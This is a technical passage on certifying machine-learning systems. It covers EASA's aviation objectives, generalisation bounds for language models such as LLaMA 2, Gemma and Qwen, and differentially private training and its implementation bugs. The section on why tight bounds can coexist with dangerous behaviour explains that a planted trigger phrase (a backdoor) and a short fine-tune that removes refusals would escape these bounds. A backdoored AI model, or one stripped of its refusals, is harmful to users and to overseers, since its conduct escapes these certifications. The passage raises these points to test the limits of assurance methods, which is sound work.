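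The formula also does not depend on the training algorithm. It covers every model in the family, so the gap it gives is the same whether the developer used Adam, plain gradient descent or a procedure designed to pick the worst model available.

### The fallback: a bound from test data

Until sharper bounds are available, EASA lets applicants use bounds from the testing phase that don't depend on the model's complexity. EASA notes a drawback, which is that the applicant needs a large test set in addition to the training set.

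Bach's guarantee for a finished predictor is a bound of this kind. Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, use a slightly sharper version, in which the margin above the measured error, for m test examples, is

√(log(1/δ)/(2m))

With 10,000 test cases and δ again at one in a million, the margin is about 0.026. This is smaller than the VC figure of 0.55, which used a thousand times as much data, because it has to hold for only one model instead of a whole family.

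However, the result applies only to that one model and contains no information about the learning algorithm. If the developer retrains, the old figure doesn't apply to the new model. EASA warns that the developer may not even be able to reuse the test set, because correcting the data after seeing the test results lets those results influence the next model. If engineers prune the network or lower its numerical precision to fit it on board, the model that flies is no longer the one they tested, so EASA asks for another evaluation on the test data after the conversion.

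LM-14 is a weak check when the bound is loose, because a loose bound is easy to verify. If the training error is 1% and the VC bound allows a gap of 55 percentage points, a test error of 4% agrees with the bound, but so would any test error up to 56%. For an applicant who uses the fallback, the check would be circular, because the bound already comes from the same test data. A proper check would need a second, untouched test set.

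### One failure in a billion

By convention, a catastrophic failure of a system on a large aircraft should happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. The table shows how many examples each method needs to reduce the margin to a given size, with δ fixed at one in a million. The last column assumes the best case for testing, in which the model makes no errors on the tests. If the true error rate is p, the chance of m clean results is (1 − p)^m, and the developer needs m to be large enough to bring this below δ.

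| Margin | VC bound, d = 1 million | Test bound | Test with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.2 × 10¹¹ | 69,000 | 1,400 |
| 0.001 | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 6.9 million | 14,000 |
| One in a billion | 5 × 10²⁵ | 7 × 10¹⁸ | 14 billion |

At one test a second, 14 billion tests would take about 440 years, and a single error would invalidate the result. VC theory has a tighter bound for models with no training errors, but it would still require more than 10¹⁶ examples in the bottom row.

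The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the aviation figure is per flight hour and the bounds are per input. A camera system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 inputs an hour, so if any single error could be catastrophic, the required error rate per image would be far below one in a billion. A single error usually couldn't be catastrophic, because engineers surround the network with filters, monitors and backups so that it doesn't have to meet the aircraft's target alone.

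Walker and Lomuscio suggest another way to reduce the testing burden. Formal verification can sometimes prove that a network gives the right answer for every input in a region. If such regions held 90% of the inputs met in use, the network could be wrong only on the other 10%, and the 14 billion clean tests would fall to about 1.4 billion, all drawn from that 10%. Their theorem, which assumes that the share of inputs in verified regions is known, lowers the margin for 10,000 tests from 0.026 to 0.019. However, according to EASA, formal methods currently appear limited to local evaluations, and small neighbourhoods around known images probably contain only a tiny share of what a camera will see.

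### Why the average error isn't enough

Backups help only if the network's errors are spread out, and no bound on average error can establish that. For example, two networks that look for a runway could each have an error rate of 1%, with the first failing on random images and the second failing on all images taken in a certain kind of fog, which make up 1% of the data. If the first network's errors are independent, a filter that needs one correct image in five would fail about once in ten billion attempts. With the second network, the filter would fail every time the aircraft flew in that kind of fog. Both networks satisfy the same generalisation bound, but only the first could be part of a safe system.

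EASA asks for other evidence about such cases. Applicants have to define an operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the model should work, and test the model at the edges of that domain, in adverse weather and on inputs outside it. This testing is probably more useful for safety than LM-04. But if the applicant uses one test set for both, the testing conflicts with the mathematics of LM-04, because a test set with deliberately added fog and snow is no longer a random sample of ordinary flights. The measured error and its margin then apply to the mixture with extra bad weather. The applicant can keep a separate random sample, or calculate an error rate for each condition and weight it by how often that condition occurs in flight.

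The independence assumption is also easy to violate. Ten thousand successive frames from ten flights provide far fewer than ten thousand independent examples, because neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene. If each flight counts as only one independent example, m is 10, and the margin for a δ of one in a million becomes 0.83.

### What the MLEAP project found

EASA commissioned a two-year research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting these objectives. The contractors were Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE, and Numalis, a company that makes verification tools. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, in *MLEAP*, reported the results in May 2024. They worked on three aviation uses:

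- Transcribing air traffic controllers' spoken instructions despite noise and different accents, with a target of 10% of words wrong.
- Finding dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target of 95% accuracy.
- Replacing the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, with a network that reproduces them completely.

The team surveyed the known generalisation bounds, selected those that suited the data and models, and tried them first on miniature networks with small datasets. Both there and on the aviation tasks, the bounds behaved differently from one architecture to another, so a conclusion drawn from one method didn't carry over to the rest. For moderately sized networks, some of the bounds were precise enough to add confidence that the behaviour seen in testing would persist, but the bounds computed for deep networks were inconclusive.

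This is a success for the theory, but a limited one, because small networks with few inputs are also the easiest to check by other means. The ACAS Xu tables, for example, have a finite number of entries, so a developer can compare the network with every entry and needs a statistical argument only for situations that fall between entries. The deep networks that handle images and speech are harder to check exhaustively, and the bounds gave no useful result for them.

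Galibert and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on the quantities used to calculate bounds. Some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so an applicant who used one to choose between two networks might pick the worse. They also question what 95% accuracy means if nobody knows how the errors are distributed. In the damage-inspection task, the 5% that the network gets wrong could be faint scratches or lightning strikes. They recommend supplementing the bounds with statistical hypothesis tests, simulation of different scenarios and conformal prediction, which attaches a range of possible answers to each output.

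Every bound still depends on representative data, but none of the tools that the team tried could measure completeness or representativeness directly. Experts had to interpret the results, so whether the theorem's key assumption holds is a matter of professional judgement.

Of the three objectives, only LM-11 examines the learning algorithm itself. EASA suggests testing the effects of replacing training examples, adding noise, mislabelling some data or starting from different random weights. Galibert and colleagues judge statistical methods suitable for this and formal methods unsuitable, because the training algorithm is probably too large to analyse formally. The applicant would therefore train the model many times and compare the results. If twenty runs produce similar networks, the process is repeatable, but all twenty networks could still fail in the same conditions, such as fog, because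 they learned from much the same data.

### The 2025 proposal and Proposed Issue 03

EASA began to turn the guidance into rules on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA describes the notice as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the notice covers supervised and unsupervised learning at Levels 1 and 2, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each area of aviation.

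EASA does not say in its summary of the proposal whether a numerical bound remains an objective. Its more recent statements have been broader. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposed questions for regulators to ask applicants, including how they have verified that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". An applicant could answer with a theorem, test results or simulations.

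EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. A reinforcement learning system learns from the results of its own actions, so its choices affect which inputs it receives next. The examples are therefore not i.i.d., and the VC bound printed under LM-04 doesn't apply as it stands. A version of the test bound still applies if the developer freezes the trained system, runs it through m independent simulated flights and counts the failures. This bounds the failure rate in the simulator, but how well the bound holds in real flight depends on how good the simulator is.

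Language models have come into scope more gradually. Issue 02 classed them as hybrid AI, a mixture of approaches, and left them for later. Waller's November 2025 presentation for EASA, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, used the same classification. Proposed Issue 03 explicitly includes language models, according to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the draft's opening chapters. The essay says the draft allows off-the-shelf models only within strict limits on how critical their function is, and with careful evaluation of their performance. It describes the aim as bounded and managed uncertainty, because nobody can verify every behaviour of a system that learns.

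The rules for off-the-shelf models in Issue 02 suggest how the objectives might work for a language model. The applicant should meet LM-04 and LM-11 from the supplier's documentation, and has to do the work itself if the documentation falls short. An applicant can't retrain a large language model twenty times to study its stability, and a VC bound for one would be useless. But the applicant can still compute a test bound, which requires only the finished model and examples it hasn't seen. It is hard to guarantee that the examples are new when the supplier trained the model on much of the public web, and someone also has to define what counts as an error in free text.

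Industry is writing its own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983. Publication was planned for the end of 2026, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of workshop slides from ELISA, an open-source project on Linux in safety-critical systems. EASA has said it expects such standards to help settle which methods count as compliance.

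## Generalisation bounds for large language models

EASA accepts bounds from test data because the known bounds from training data are too loose for large networks. Since 2023, several groups have used training data to compute bounds that guarantee language models perform better than random guessing, but most of these bounds apply to a compressed or otherwise altered version of the model.

### Why the classical bounds failed

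In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on images whose correct labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks still learned to reproduce every training label in CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small images, although nothing they learned could help them classify new images. The same kinds of network generalised well when trained on the correct labels.

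A classical bound covers every network in a family, so it must allow for one that memorised random labels. With ten classes, that network's test accuracy is about 90 percentage points below its training accuracy. The bound must be at least that loose for the whole family, which makes it useless for a network that learned real patterns.

Classical bounds rely on uniform convergence, which means that training error and true error are close for every model in the family at once. Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that this approach can fail even when the family is restricted to the models that training actually finds. In one of their examples, a network learns to tell apart two high-dimensional spheres, one inside the other, and does well on new points. But if every training point is moved to the other sphere and relabelled to match, the network gets nearly all of the moved points wrong, even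 though they look like an ordinary sample from the same distribution. Uniform convergence requires the network's error on that sample to be close to its true error too, so any bound proved this way is nearly vacuous.

Their argument concerns the network exactly as trained, so a useful bound on a simplified version of it is still possible.

### The compression bound

Suppose that a developer can write the trained model in K bits, using a code chosen before anyone saw the data. At most 2^K models can be written this way. Take any one of them, and let n be the number of independent training examples and Δ the range of the loss. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the model's true loss exceeds its training loss by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²/Δ²). The chance that this happens for any of the 2^K models is at most 2^K times as large. Setting that equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with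 probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ Δ √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

The inequality holds simultaneously for all K-bit models, so it holds for the one that training produces, whatever the algorithm. If the developer doesn't fix K in advance, longer models get a smaller share of δ, which adds about 2 ln K to the numerator.

This bound can distinguish memorising from learning. A network that has memorised n random yes-or-no labels takes at least about n bits to describe, because anyone with the network and the inputs could recover the labels. With K = n, the formula gives a gap of 0.59, which is vacuous. A network that has found a real pattern may fit into far fewer bits, which would give a smaller gap.

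*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) reports a fine-tuning update of 7,726 bits and a set of 456,285 mathematics problems. With these figures and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a gap of 7.7 percentage points in accuracy.

For a large model with a billion parameters at two bits each and 10¹² tokens of text, K is 2 × 10⁹ and the square root is 0.026. To bound the gap, we multiply this by the range of the loss. A language model's loss on a token is usually −log₂ of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits. This loss has no upper limit, because the probability can be arbitrarily close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits it by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing.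 With α = 0.1 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the range is 18.1 bits and the gap is about 0.5 bits. This bound is useful, because random guessing has a loss of 15 bits a token.

This bound depends on treating every token as a separate example, but neighbouring tokens are not independent. If the same text consists of a billion documents of 1,000 tokens each, and only whole documents count as examples, the gap grows to 15.1 bits and the bound is vacuous.

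### What it takes to count tokens

*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) counts tokens as data points without assuming that they are independent. For each token, the method takes the difference between the model's actual loss and the loss expected given the preceding text. These differences have mean zero given that text, even when each token depends on everything before it. They therefore form a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality limits how far their sum is likely to be from zero, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent draws.

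The bound assumes that the documents are independent draws from one source, that each token is a random draw given the text before it, and that the model can't look back past the start of a document. Its drawback is that it limits only the average loss that would result from redrawing the next token after each context in the dataset. It doesn't cover contexts that don't occur in the dataset.

Lotfi and colleagues defend this quantity by arguing that many different tokens could follow a typical context, so a model can't do well by memorising the one that did. They also found that an estimate of it correlated 97.9% with accuracy on other tasks across GPT-2 models of different sizes. But GPT-2 came in only four sizes, and almost anything that improves with size would correlate strongly with accuracy. This restriction matters a good deal for a chatbot, because a user's prompt is usually a new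 context.

### The PAC-Bayes version

PAC-Bayes theory replaces the count of bits with a more flexible penalty. Before seeing the data, the developer chooses a prior, which spreads a total weight of 1 over all possible models. Training then produces a second distribution, the posterior, concentrated on models that fit the data. The penalty in the bound grows with the distance between the two distributions. If the posterior is a single model and the prior gives each K-bit model a weight of 2^−K, the penalty is K ln 2, as before.

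The bound's complexity term can be much smaller when the posterior over weights is spread out. If a network works equally well after small random changes to its weights, a less precise description of those weights is enough. However, the guarantee then covers the average performance of networks drawn at random from the posterior, not the single fixed network that a developer normally releases.

### From GPT-2 to LLaMA 2

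In 2023, Lotfi and colleagues proved the first non-vacuous generalisation bounds for large language models. They trained GPT-2-type models with up to about 800 million parameters on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with 9 billion tokens. They counted each document as one example, which gave them only about 8 million examples. With α = 0.1, keeping the gap to 5 bits would therefore leave about 1.6 million bits for the whole model, or 0.002 bits per parameter. To compress the models that far, they froze the random starting weights, which can be regenerated from a seed, and trained only a short list of numbers that determines the changes to them.

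The resulting bounds beat random guessing on both next-token loss and how often the model's top guess is wrong. Larger models had better bounds, which is evidence against the view that they only memorise more. But the bounds apply to the compressed models, which wrote ungrammatical text.

Counting tokens made such severe compression unnecessary. In 2024, Lotfi and colleagues used the Amber dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens to obtain non-vacuous bounds on next-token loss for Meta's LLaMA 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The models had been quantised after training, meaning that each weight was rounded to two, three or four bits. With the same smoothing as in the example above, the formula puts the bound for the two-bit version of the 70-billion-parameter model about 3.6 bits above the measured loss. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the gap is about 1.2 bits.

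These models write good text and people use them, but the bound covers the quantised copy, which may behave differently from the original. In the same paper, compression damaged a model's recall of memorised facts faster than its ability to recognise patterns. The bound was also computed on text from Amber, a public dataset, and Meta has not published the text it trained LLaMA 2 on. The theorem still applies, because it holds for every model of the given length, but the guarantee then covers only text like Amber's.

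### Bounds for unmodified networks

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, reported bounds for 30 trained image classifiers without modifying them. To compute each bound, they divided the space of images into 200 regions and added a penalty to the training error. With the best choice of regions, the bounds on classification error were between 30% and 46%, while the measured errors were between 12% and 30%.

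The theorem can't be correct as stated. It allows the model to depend on the training data, but its penalty depends only on how many training images fall into each region. With the best regions, the penalty is 26.5 percentage points for every network. A lookup table that stores the label of every training image and answers wrongly on all others has zero training error, so the theorem would limit its true error to 26.5%, but its true error is 100%. The networks that memorised random labels are a realistic version of the same counterexample. The proof replaces the trained model with a fixed one and averages over the possibilities afterwards, and this step probably fails to account for the model's dependence on the data.

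Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, raised a different objection, that Than and Phan originally derived the regions from the training set, which seemed to violate their own theorem. Than and Phan also describe random regions and regions from held-out images, which would answer this objection but not the one about the lookup table. When Bazinet and colleagues used regions from separate data on two simpler image tasks with ten classes, the bounds on the error rate were 87% and 91%, about the error rate of random guessing.

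One method uses a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the target. It bounds the surrogate's loss by compression or a similar technique, then uses fresh data to bound the disagreement between the two models. The target's loss is at most the sum of the two bounds. One target was GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The bound on its Huber loss, a measure of the distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, was 0.152. The measured loss was 0.010, and the largest possible loss was 0.18. For DistilBERT, a smaller language model, the bound was 0.059 and the measured loss was 0.012.

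The surrogate method is more useful for comparing two versions of one model. Bazinet and colleagues quantised these classifiers to four bits and could guarantee that the error rate rose by no more than about 2 percentage points. A developer who has tested the original could apply such a bound to the version that ships, and would need only unlabelled data to compute it.

*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) gives generalisation bounds for the original GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma-2B. It uses a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that describes a model's internal activity as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. The model and the autoencoder are fixed in advance, so the bound's complexity penalty depends only on the choice of dictionary entries. The bound on the smoothed next-token loss is 14.84 bits for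 GPT-2 Small and 13.60 for Gemma-2B. The measured losses, with the autoencoder inserted, were 7.37 and 6.43, and random guessing would give 15.62 and 17.97.

The smoothing was heavy, with α = 0.5, so half of every prediction came from uniform guessing. This keeps the loss on any prediction below 20 bits, whereas the unsmoothed loss could be far higher. A bound on the smoothed loss therefore provides little information about the model's most confident mistakes.

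### Bounds for prompts and for fine-tuning

A generalisation bound for an adapted model can treat the original model as fixed and include a complexity term only for the adaptation. Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, did this for a prompt. They searched for wording that would get Gemini 2.0 Flash to label hate speech, and used a language model's probability for each prompt as the prior. The prompt "Is this hate speech?" is short and probable under that model, so its complexity term is small. Using at most 160 examples, they bounded its error at 46.8% with 90% confidence, while the measured error was 11.2%. The bound covers the choice of prompt and takes Gemini's weights as given.

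Zhu and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model generates answers and a program checks them. They trained a teacher from Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. They then trained a student to imitate the teacher while changing only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each of those to one of five levels. The whole update for mathematics took 7,726 bits, less than a kilobyte.

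The bound is a lower limit on task accuracy. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, it was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Part of the gap between the bound and the student's measured accuracy comes from estimating accuracy on 4,096 sampled problems instead of the full set. These bounds are much tighter than the other results for language models, but they apply only to the quantised student and not to the teacher, which was more accurate.

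Both results assume that the base model didn't depend on the examples. The mathematics problems come from a public collection that is older than Qwen3.5, and the hate-speech comments are public too. If the base model saw them in training, it may already contain some of the answers, and the length of the update no longer measures everything the data contributed. Zhu and colleagues don't count the length of the base model, so an assessor would need to know what was in its training data.

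### Why a tight bound can coexist with dangerous behaviour

Next-token loss measures how well a model predicts text from a source. If the source contains instructions for making a poison, a model that continues them accurately has a lower loss than one that refuses. Task accuracy is similarly limited because it measures only whether the final answer is correct, not what else the model did to get there.

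A bound on the average loss would also not reveal a planted trigger phrase that changes the model's predictions for one token in 10,000. Even if each of those predictions has the maximum smoothed loss, the average rises by less than 0.002 bits. The slack in the LLaMA 2 bounds is hundreds of times larger, so models with and without the trigger would get practically the same bound.

None of these bounds carries over automatically to prompts unlike the training data. The token bound excludes new contexts by construction. Zhu and colleagues state that their bound fails under a change of domain unless the developer has labelled examples from the new domain. Those examples make it possible to prove a new bound, but it is an ordinary test-set bound that no longer depends on the length of the update.

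Fine-tuning creates another problem, because developers usually add safety training after a model has learned to predict text. Lotfi and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA 2 had looser bounds than the base versions. Fine-tuning for dialogue had made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, which is the only thing the bound measures. An assessor who preferred the model with the tighter bound would choose the base version.

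A bound on the base model also can't limit what later fine-tuning does. In experiments by Zhu and colleagues, every update fitted into a kilobyte, and one raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Nothing in the mathematics prevents an equally short update from removing a model's refusals. The developer would need a new bound for the fine-tuned model, on a quantity that measures refusals.

### Comparison with a held-out test

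The table compares the gap between each bound and the measured value with the margin that Hoeffding's inequality gives for 10,000 independent held-out examples at 95% confidence. The LLaMA 2 figure comes from the formula, as above.

| Model and quantity | Bound's distance from the measured value | Margin with 10,000 held-out examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 70B at two bits, next-token loss | 3.6 bits | 0.2 bits |
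| GPT-2 Small, next-token loss | 7.5 bits | 0.2 bits |
| Gemma-2B, next-token loss | 7.2 bits | 0.2 bits |
| GPT-2 review classifier, Huber loss | 0.142 | 0.002 |
| Qwen student, task accuracy | 6 to 11 points | 1.2 points |

The held-out test is tighter in every row, and it applies to the original model without compression. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede this for their own certificate, which they justify as an explanation of why the model generalises. That is a fair scientific aim, and the compression results show that these models have learned regularities in their data. But the explanation adds little for an assessor who only wants the error rate.

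The main practical advantage of a compression bound is that it remains valid even if the model was trained on every example used to compute it. This helps when nobody can guarantee that the test data was kept out of training, since training on test data can make a model look far better than it is. The LLaMA 2 bounds hold even if Meta trained the model on all of Amber. The fine-tuning bounds lack this advantage for the base model, since they assume that it was not trained on the examples.

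In principle a developer could also apply the compression bound directly to safety. Zhu and colleagues point out that the bound can apply to a quantity other than the one that training maximised, so it could cover the rate of harmful answers to a set of prompts, as long as someone can judge each answer. But for an update of 7,726 bits, a margin of one percentage point would require about 27 million prompts, while a held-out test would need about 15,000 for the same margin.

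## Differentially private training: a guarantee that reaches the deployed model

Differential privacy is a property of a training algorithm that limits how much any single training record can influence the model. Unlike most generalisation bounds for language models, this guarantee applies to the released weights, and it still holds after the developer has built a product around them. Developers want such a limit because language models memorise some of their training text, which may include phone numbers and private messages, and users can sometimes extract it.

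### The definition, and what it means for an attacker

Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one record. A training algorithm M, which involves some randomness, is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of models that training might produce,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

When ε is small, training produces any given model with nearly the same probability whether or not the record is in the training data. The δ term allows very unlikely results to break the e^ε limit.

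Now suppose that an attacker has the trained model and wants to know whether the developer used a particular record. Let S be the set of models that lead the attacker to answer "yes". As Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) explain in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, the definition then becomes a limit on the attack:

detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

If ε is 2 and δ is negligible, the factor e^ε is about 7.4, so an attacker who accepts a 1% false-alarm rate has at most a 7.4% chance of detecting that a record was used in training. This limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record. The protection weakens quickly as ε grows. With ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000, and the definition permits a detection chance above 99.9% at the same false-alarm rate.

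### DP-SGD step by step

Developers usually achieve this property with differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. For a dataset of N records, each step goes as follows:

1. Put each record into the batch with probability q, independently of the others. This is called Poisson sampling.
2. Compute the gradient for each record in the batch separately, and clip it: if it is longer than a fixed limit C, shrink it to length C.
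3. Add up the clipped gradients, then add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
4. Divide by the expected batch size, qN, and take an ordinary gradient step.

After clipping, one record can shift the sum by at most C, whatever it contains, and the noise makes a shift of that size hard to detect. Google's language model VaultGemma used σ = 0.614, which means the noise had a standard deviation of 0.614C. An attacker who knew which batch would have contained a record would have to detect a shift of C against that noise to tell whether the record was used. With a 1% false-alarm rate, the attacker would detect the shift about 24% of the time.

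Random sampling makes the attack much harder. If VaultGemma's 13 trillion training tokens fill about 13 billion sequences, each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of entering a given batch. The attacker's detection rate from one step then falls from 24% to about 1.001%, hardly better than guessing.

These small gains add up over a run, which for VaultGemma had 100,000 steps. A program called a privacy accountant calculates an upper limit on the total ε from q, σ and the number of steps, and some accountants give tighter limits than others. For one run of 10,000 steps, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024), in *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, obtained two correct limits, ε < 3.43 with one accounting method and ε < 1.96 with a tighter one.

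### Why the proof carries over to the product

The proof treats training as a series of noisy sums. Everything else in training, including the choice of the next weights, is a calculation on those sums. The loss function affects the sums only through its gradients, and clipping limits their length for any loss function, so the proof doesn't need convexity. It doesn't need convergence either, because a run that diverges has the same privacy guarantee, even though the resulting model is useless. A developer can also feed the noisy gradients to Adam, and the gaps in Adam's convergence theory don't affect the guarantee.

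The proof also assumes nothing about the data. The definition covers every pair of neighbouring datasets, including ones that an adversary has constructed, so the records can depend on each other in any way. The algorithm itself makes the proof's assumptions true. The probabilities come from random numbers that the developer's code generates, whereas those in a generalisation bound come from how the data were collected. The developer also chooses C and σ, unlike the smoothness constant L in a convergence theorem.

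The guarantee also holds after later processing. Let h be anything someone does to the trained model, such as rounding its weights, fine-tuning it on other data or asking it questions. The probability that h produces a result in some set S is the probability that training produced a model that h maps into S. The definition already covers that set of models, so the result of h has the same ε and δ. The guarantee therefore applies to the deployed system for any prompt, and distribution shift doesn't affect it.

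The guarantee extends to the deployed model as long as no later step uses the protected records again. If a developer connects the model to a search tool over the same documents, the tool can reveal them no matter how small ε is for the weights.

### VaultGemma

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters. Google trained it with differential privacy from the start, on the same mixture of web pages, code and science articles as its earlier Gemma 2 models. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and describe the model as the largest open-weight language model trained this way up to then.

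The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google packed its documents into sequences of this length, so a sequence may contain several short documents or a piece of a long one. The ε of 2 therefore applies to a page or two of text, not to a whole book or everything one person wrote.

Privacy made the model considerably worse, as these benchmark scores show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
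|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues rate VaultGemma as comparable to non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of its gap to Gemma 3 may come from using the older Gemma 2 recipe rather than from privacy. But the large drop on TriviaQA is to be expected from private training, because a rare fact may appear in only a few sequences, and the algorithm is designed to learn little from any one of them.

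Private training also takes a lot of computation. The amount of noise in the sum doesn't depend on how many records are in the batch, so developers use huge batches to make the noise small relative to the sum. VaultGemma's batches had about 518,000 sequences, spread over 2,048 chips. Sinha and McKenna (2025) note in *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement, that the noise also makes training less stable. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025) report in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* that a pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD as with ordinary training. They also retested 11 published improvements to private training on image tasks, and only seven produced the full claimed gains on other datasets or models.

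Developers can lose less accuracy by taking an ordinary pretrained model and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. Bao and Bindschaedler collected results for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, in which private training from scratch reached 82.5% accuracy with ε = 8, while a model pretrained on other images and then fine-tuned privately reached 96.7% with ε = 1. But the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data, and anything the model memorised in pretraining is still there. An assessor who reads "ε = 1" on a product should ask which data it refers to.

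To check for memorisation, Sinha and colleagues took about a million samples of VaultGemma's training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and tested whether it produced the next 50. They found no memorised text, while every non-private Gemma model had produced some. Diwan, Wang and Alabi argue in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that this test probably misses the sequences a model is most likely to memorise. The theorem doesn't depend on the test and covers those sequences too, but its guarantee is limited to ε = 2.

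### Shuffled batches reported as random samples

The privacy calculation assumes Poisson sampling, which produces batches of varying size. Most training software shuffles the dataset and cuts it into equal batches, because hardware handles these more efficiently. Abadi and colleagues, who brought DP-SGD to deep learning in 2016, acknowledged that they shuffled in practice but assumed independent sampling "for ease of analysis". Many later developers did the same. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (2024) describes this mismatch as common even in state-of-the-art implementations.

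Chua and colleagues calculated how much the privacy guarantee can weaken when training uses shuffling instead of Poisson sampling. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with σ = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ε is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling but above 10.99 with shuffling. The factor that multiplies the false-alarm rate therefore rises from about 7 to about 60,000.

The difference arises because a shuffled record appears exactly once in each pass, in a batch of fixed size. It takes another record's place, so an attacker who knows the other records can get clues about which batch contained it. In the worst case here, shuffling hides the record hardly any better than processing the data in a fixed, known order, for which ε is about 11.0. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an attacker who knows the order could detect the record about 37% of the time, five times as often as the reported ε permits. No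 simple factor can correct for this, because shuffling has the smaller δ when ε is large enough.

This case failed the first of the five questions for any theorem about training, because the developer did not run the algorithm in the proof. The mismatch could be fixed. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis to several passes and gave a practical way to do Poisson sampling on large datasets. VaultGemma uses a version of this method, which pads batches that are too small and cuts those that are too large. The seven researchers who wrote the original shuffling paper all worked on the model.

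### Errors in the code and in the proof

A program can also fail to implement its intended algorithm correctly. Cebere and colleagues looked for such bugs by running privacy code on two neighbouring datasets with the same random numbers. In the second run, they made each noise-adding step return the same output as in the first. If the code was correct, any other value that was supposed to be independent of the private data would be identical in both runs, and the inputs to the noise steps would differ by no more than the declared limit.

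They audited 12 open-source libraries and reported 13 privacy violations in February 2026. Some were simple slips:

- SmartNoise, a data-analysis toolkit, limited extreme values in a dataset and then computed its result from the original, unlimited data.
- Synthcity, which generates artificial data, had a formula that could set the amount of noise to zero.
- MOSTLY AI's data generator applied two private procedures to the same column, each at the full ε, and counted only one of them.

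Such bugs are hard to notice in ordinary use. The training loss doesn't reveal them, because a model trained with too little noise probably performs slightly better than one trained with the right amount.

Cebere and colleagues found no violations in JAX Privacy, the library that supplied VaultGemma's clipping and noise. This is mildly reassuring, but they stress that a clean audit doesn't prove the code correct, since it covers only the datasets and code paths tested. The US standards institute NIST advises on such pitfalls in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025).

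One of the 13 violations was in Opacus, Meta's library for private training. In step 4 of DP-SGD, Opacus computes the expected batch size from the number of records in the dataset. If one of two neighbouring datasets has an extra record, that number is itself private.

*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) showed that the same problem affects the standard proof. The proof analyses the noisy sum from step 3, but the algorithm uses the result of step 4, after the division. If both neighbouring datasets have the same divisor, the division is later processing that doesn't weaken the guarantee. But if one dataset has N records and the other has N + 1, the divisors differ, and so does the size of the noise after division. A single coordinate reveals almost nothing about this size, but an attacker can combine the thousands or millions of coordinates in a network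 to estimate it. With four records against five, the size of the noise differs by 20%, and an attacker who knows the records could estimate it to within half a percent from one training step of a network with 26,000 parameters.

Wang and colleagues tested four published private-training algorithms and measured more leakage in each than the standard analysis permits. Three use Opacus, and the team reran those three on an older version of it that matched the published descriptions.

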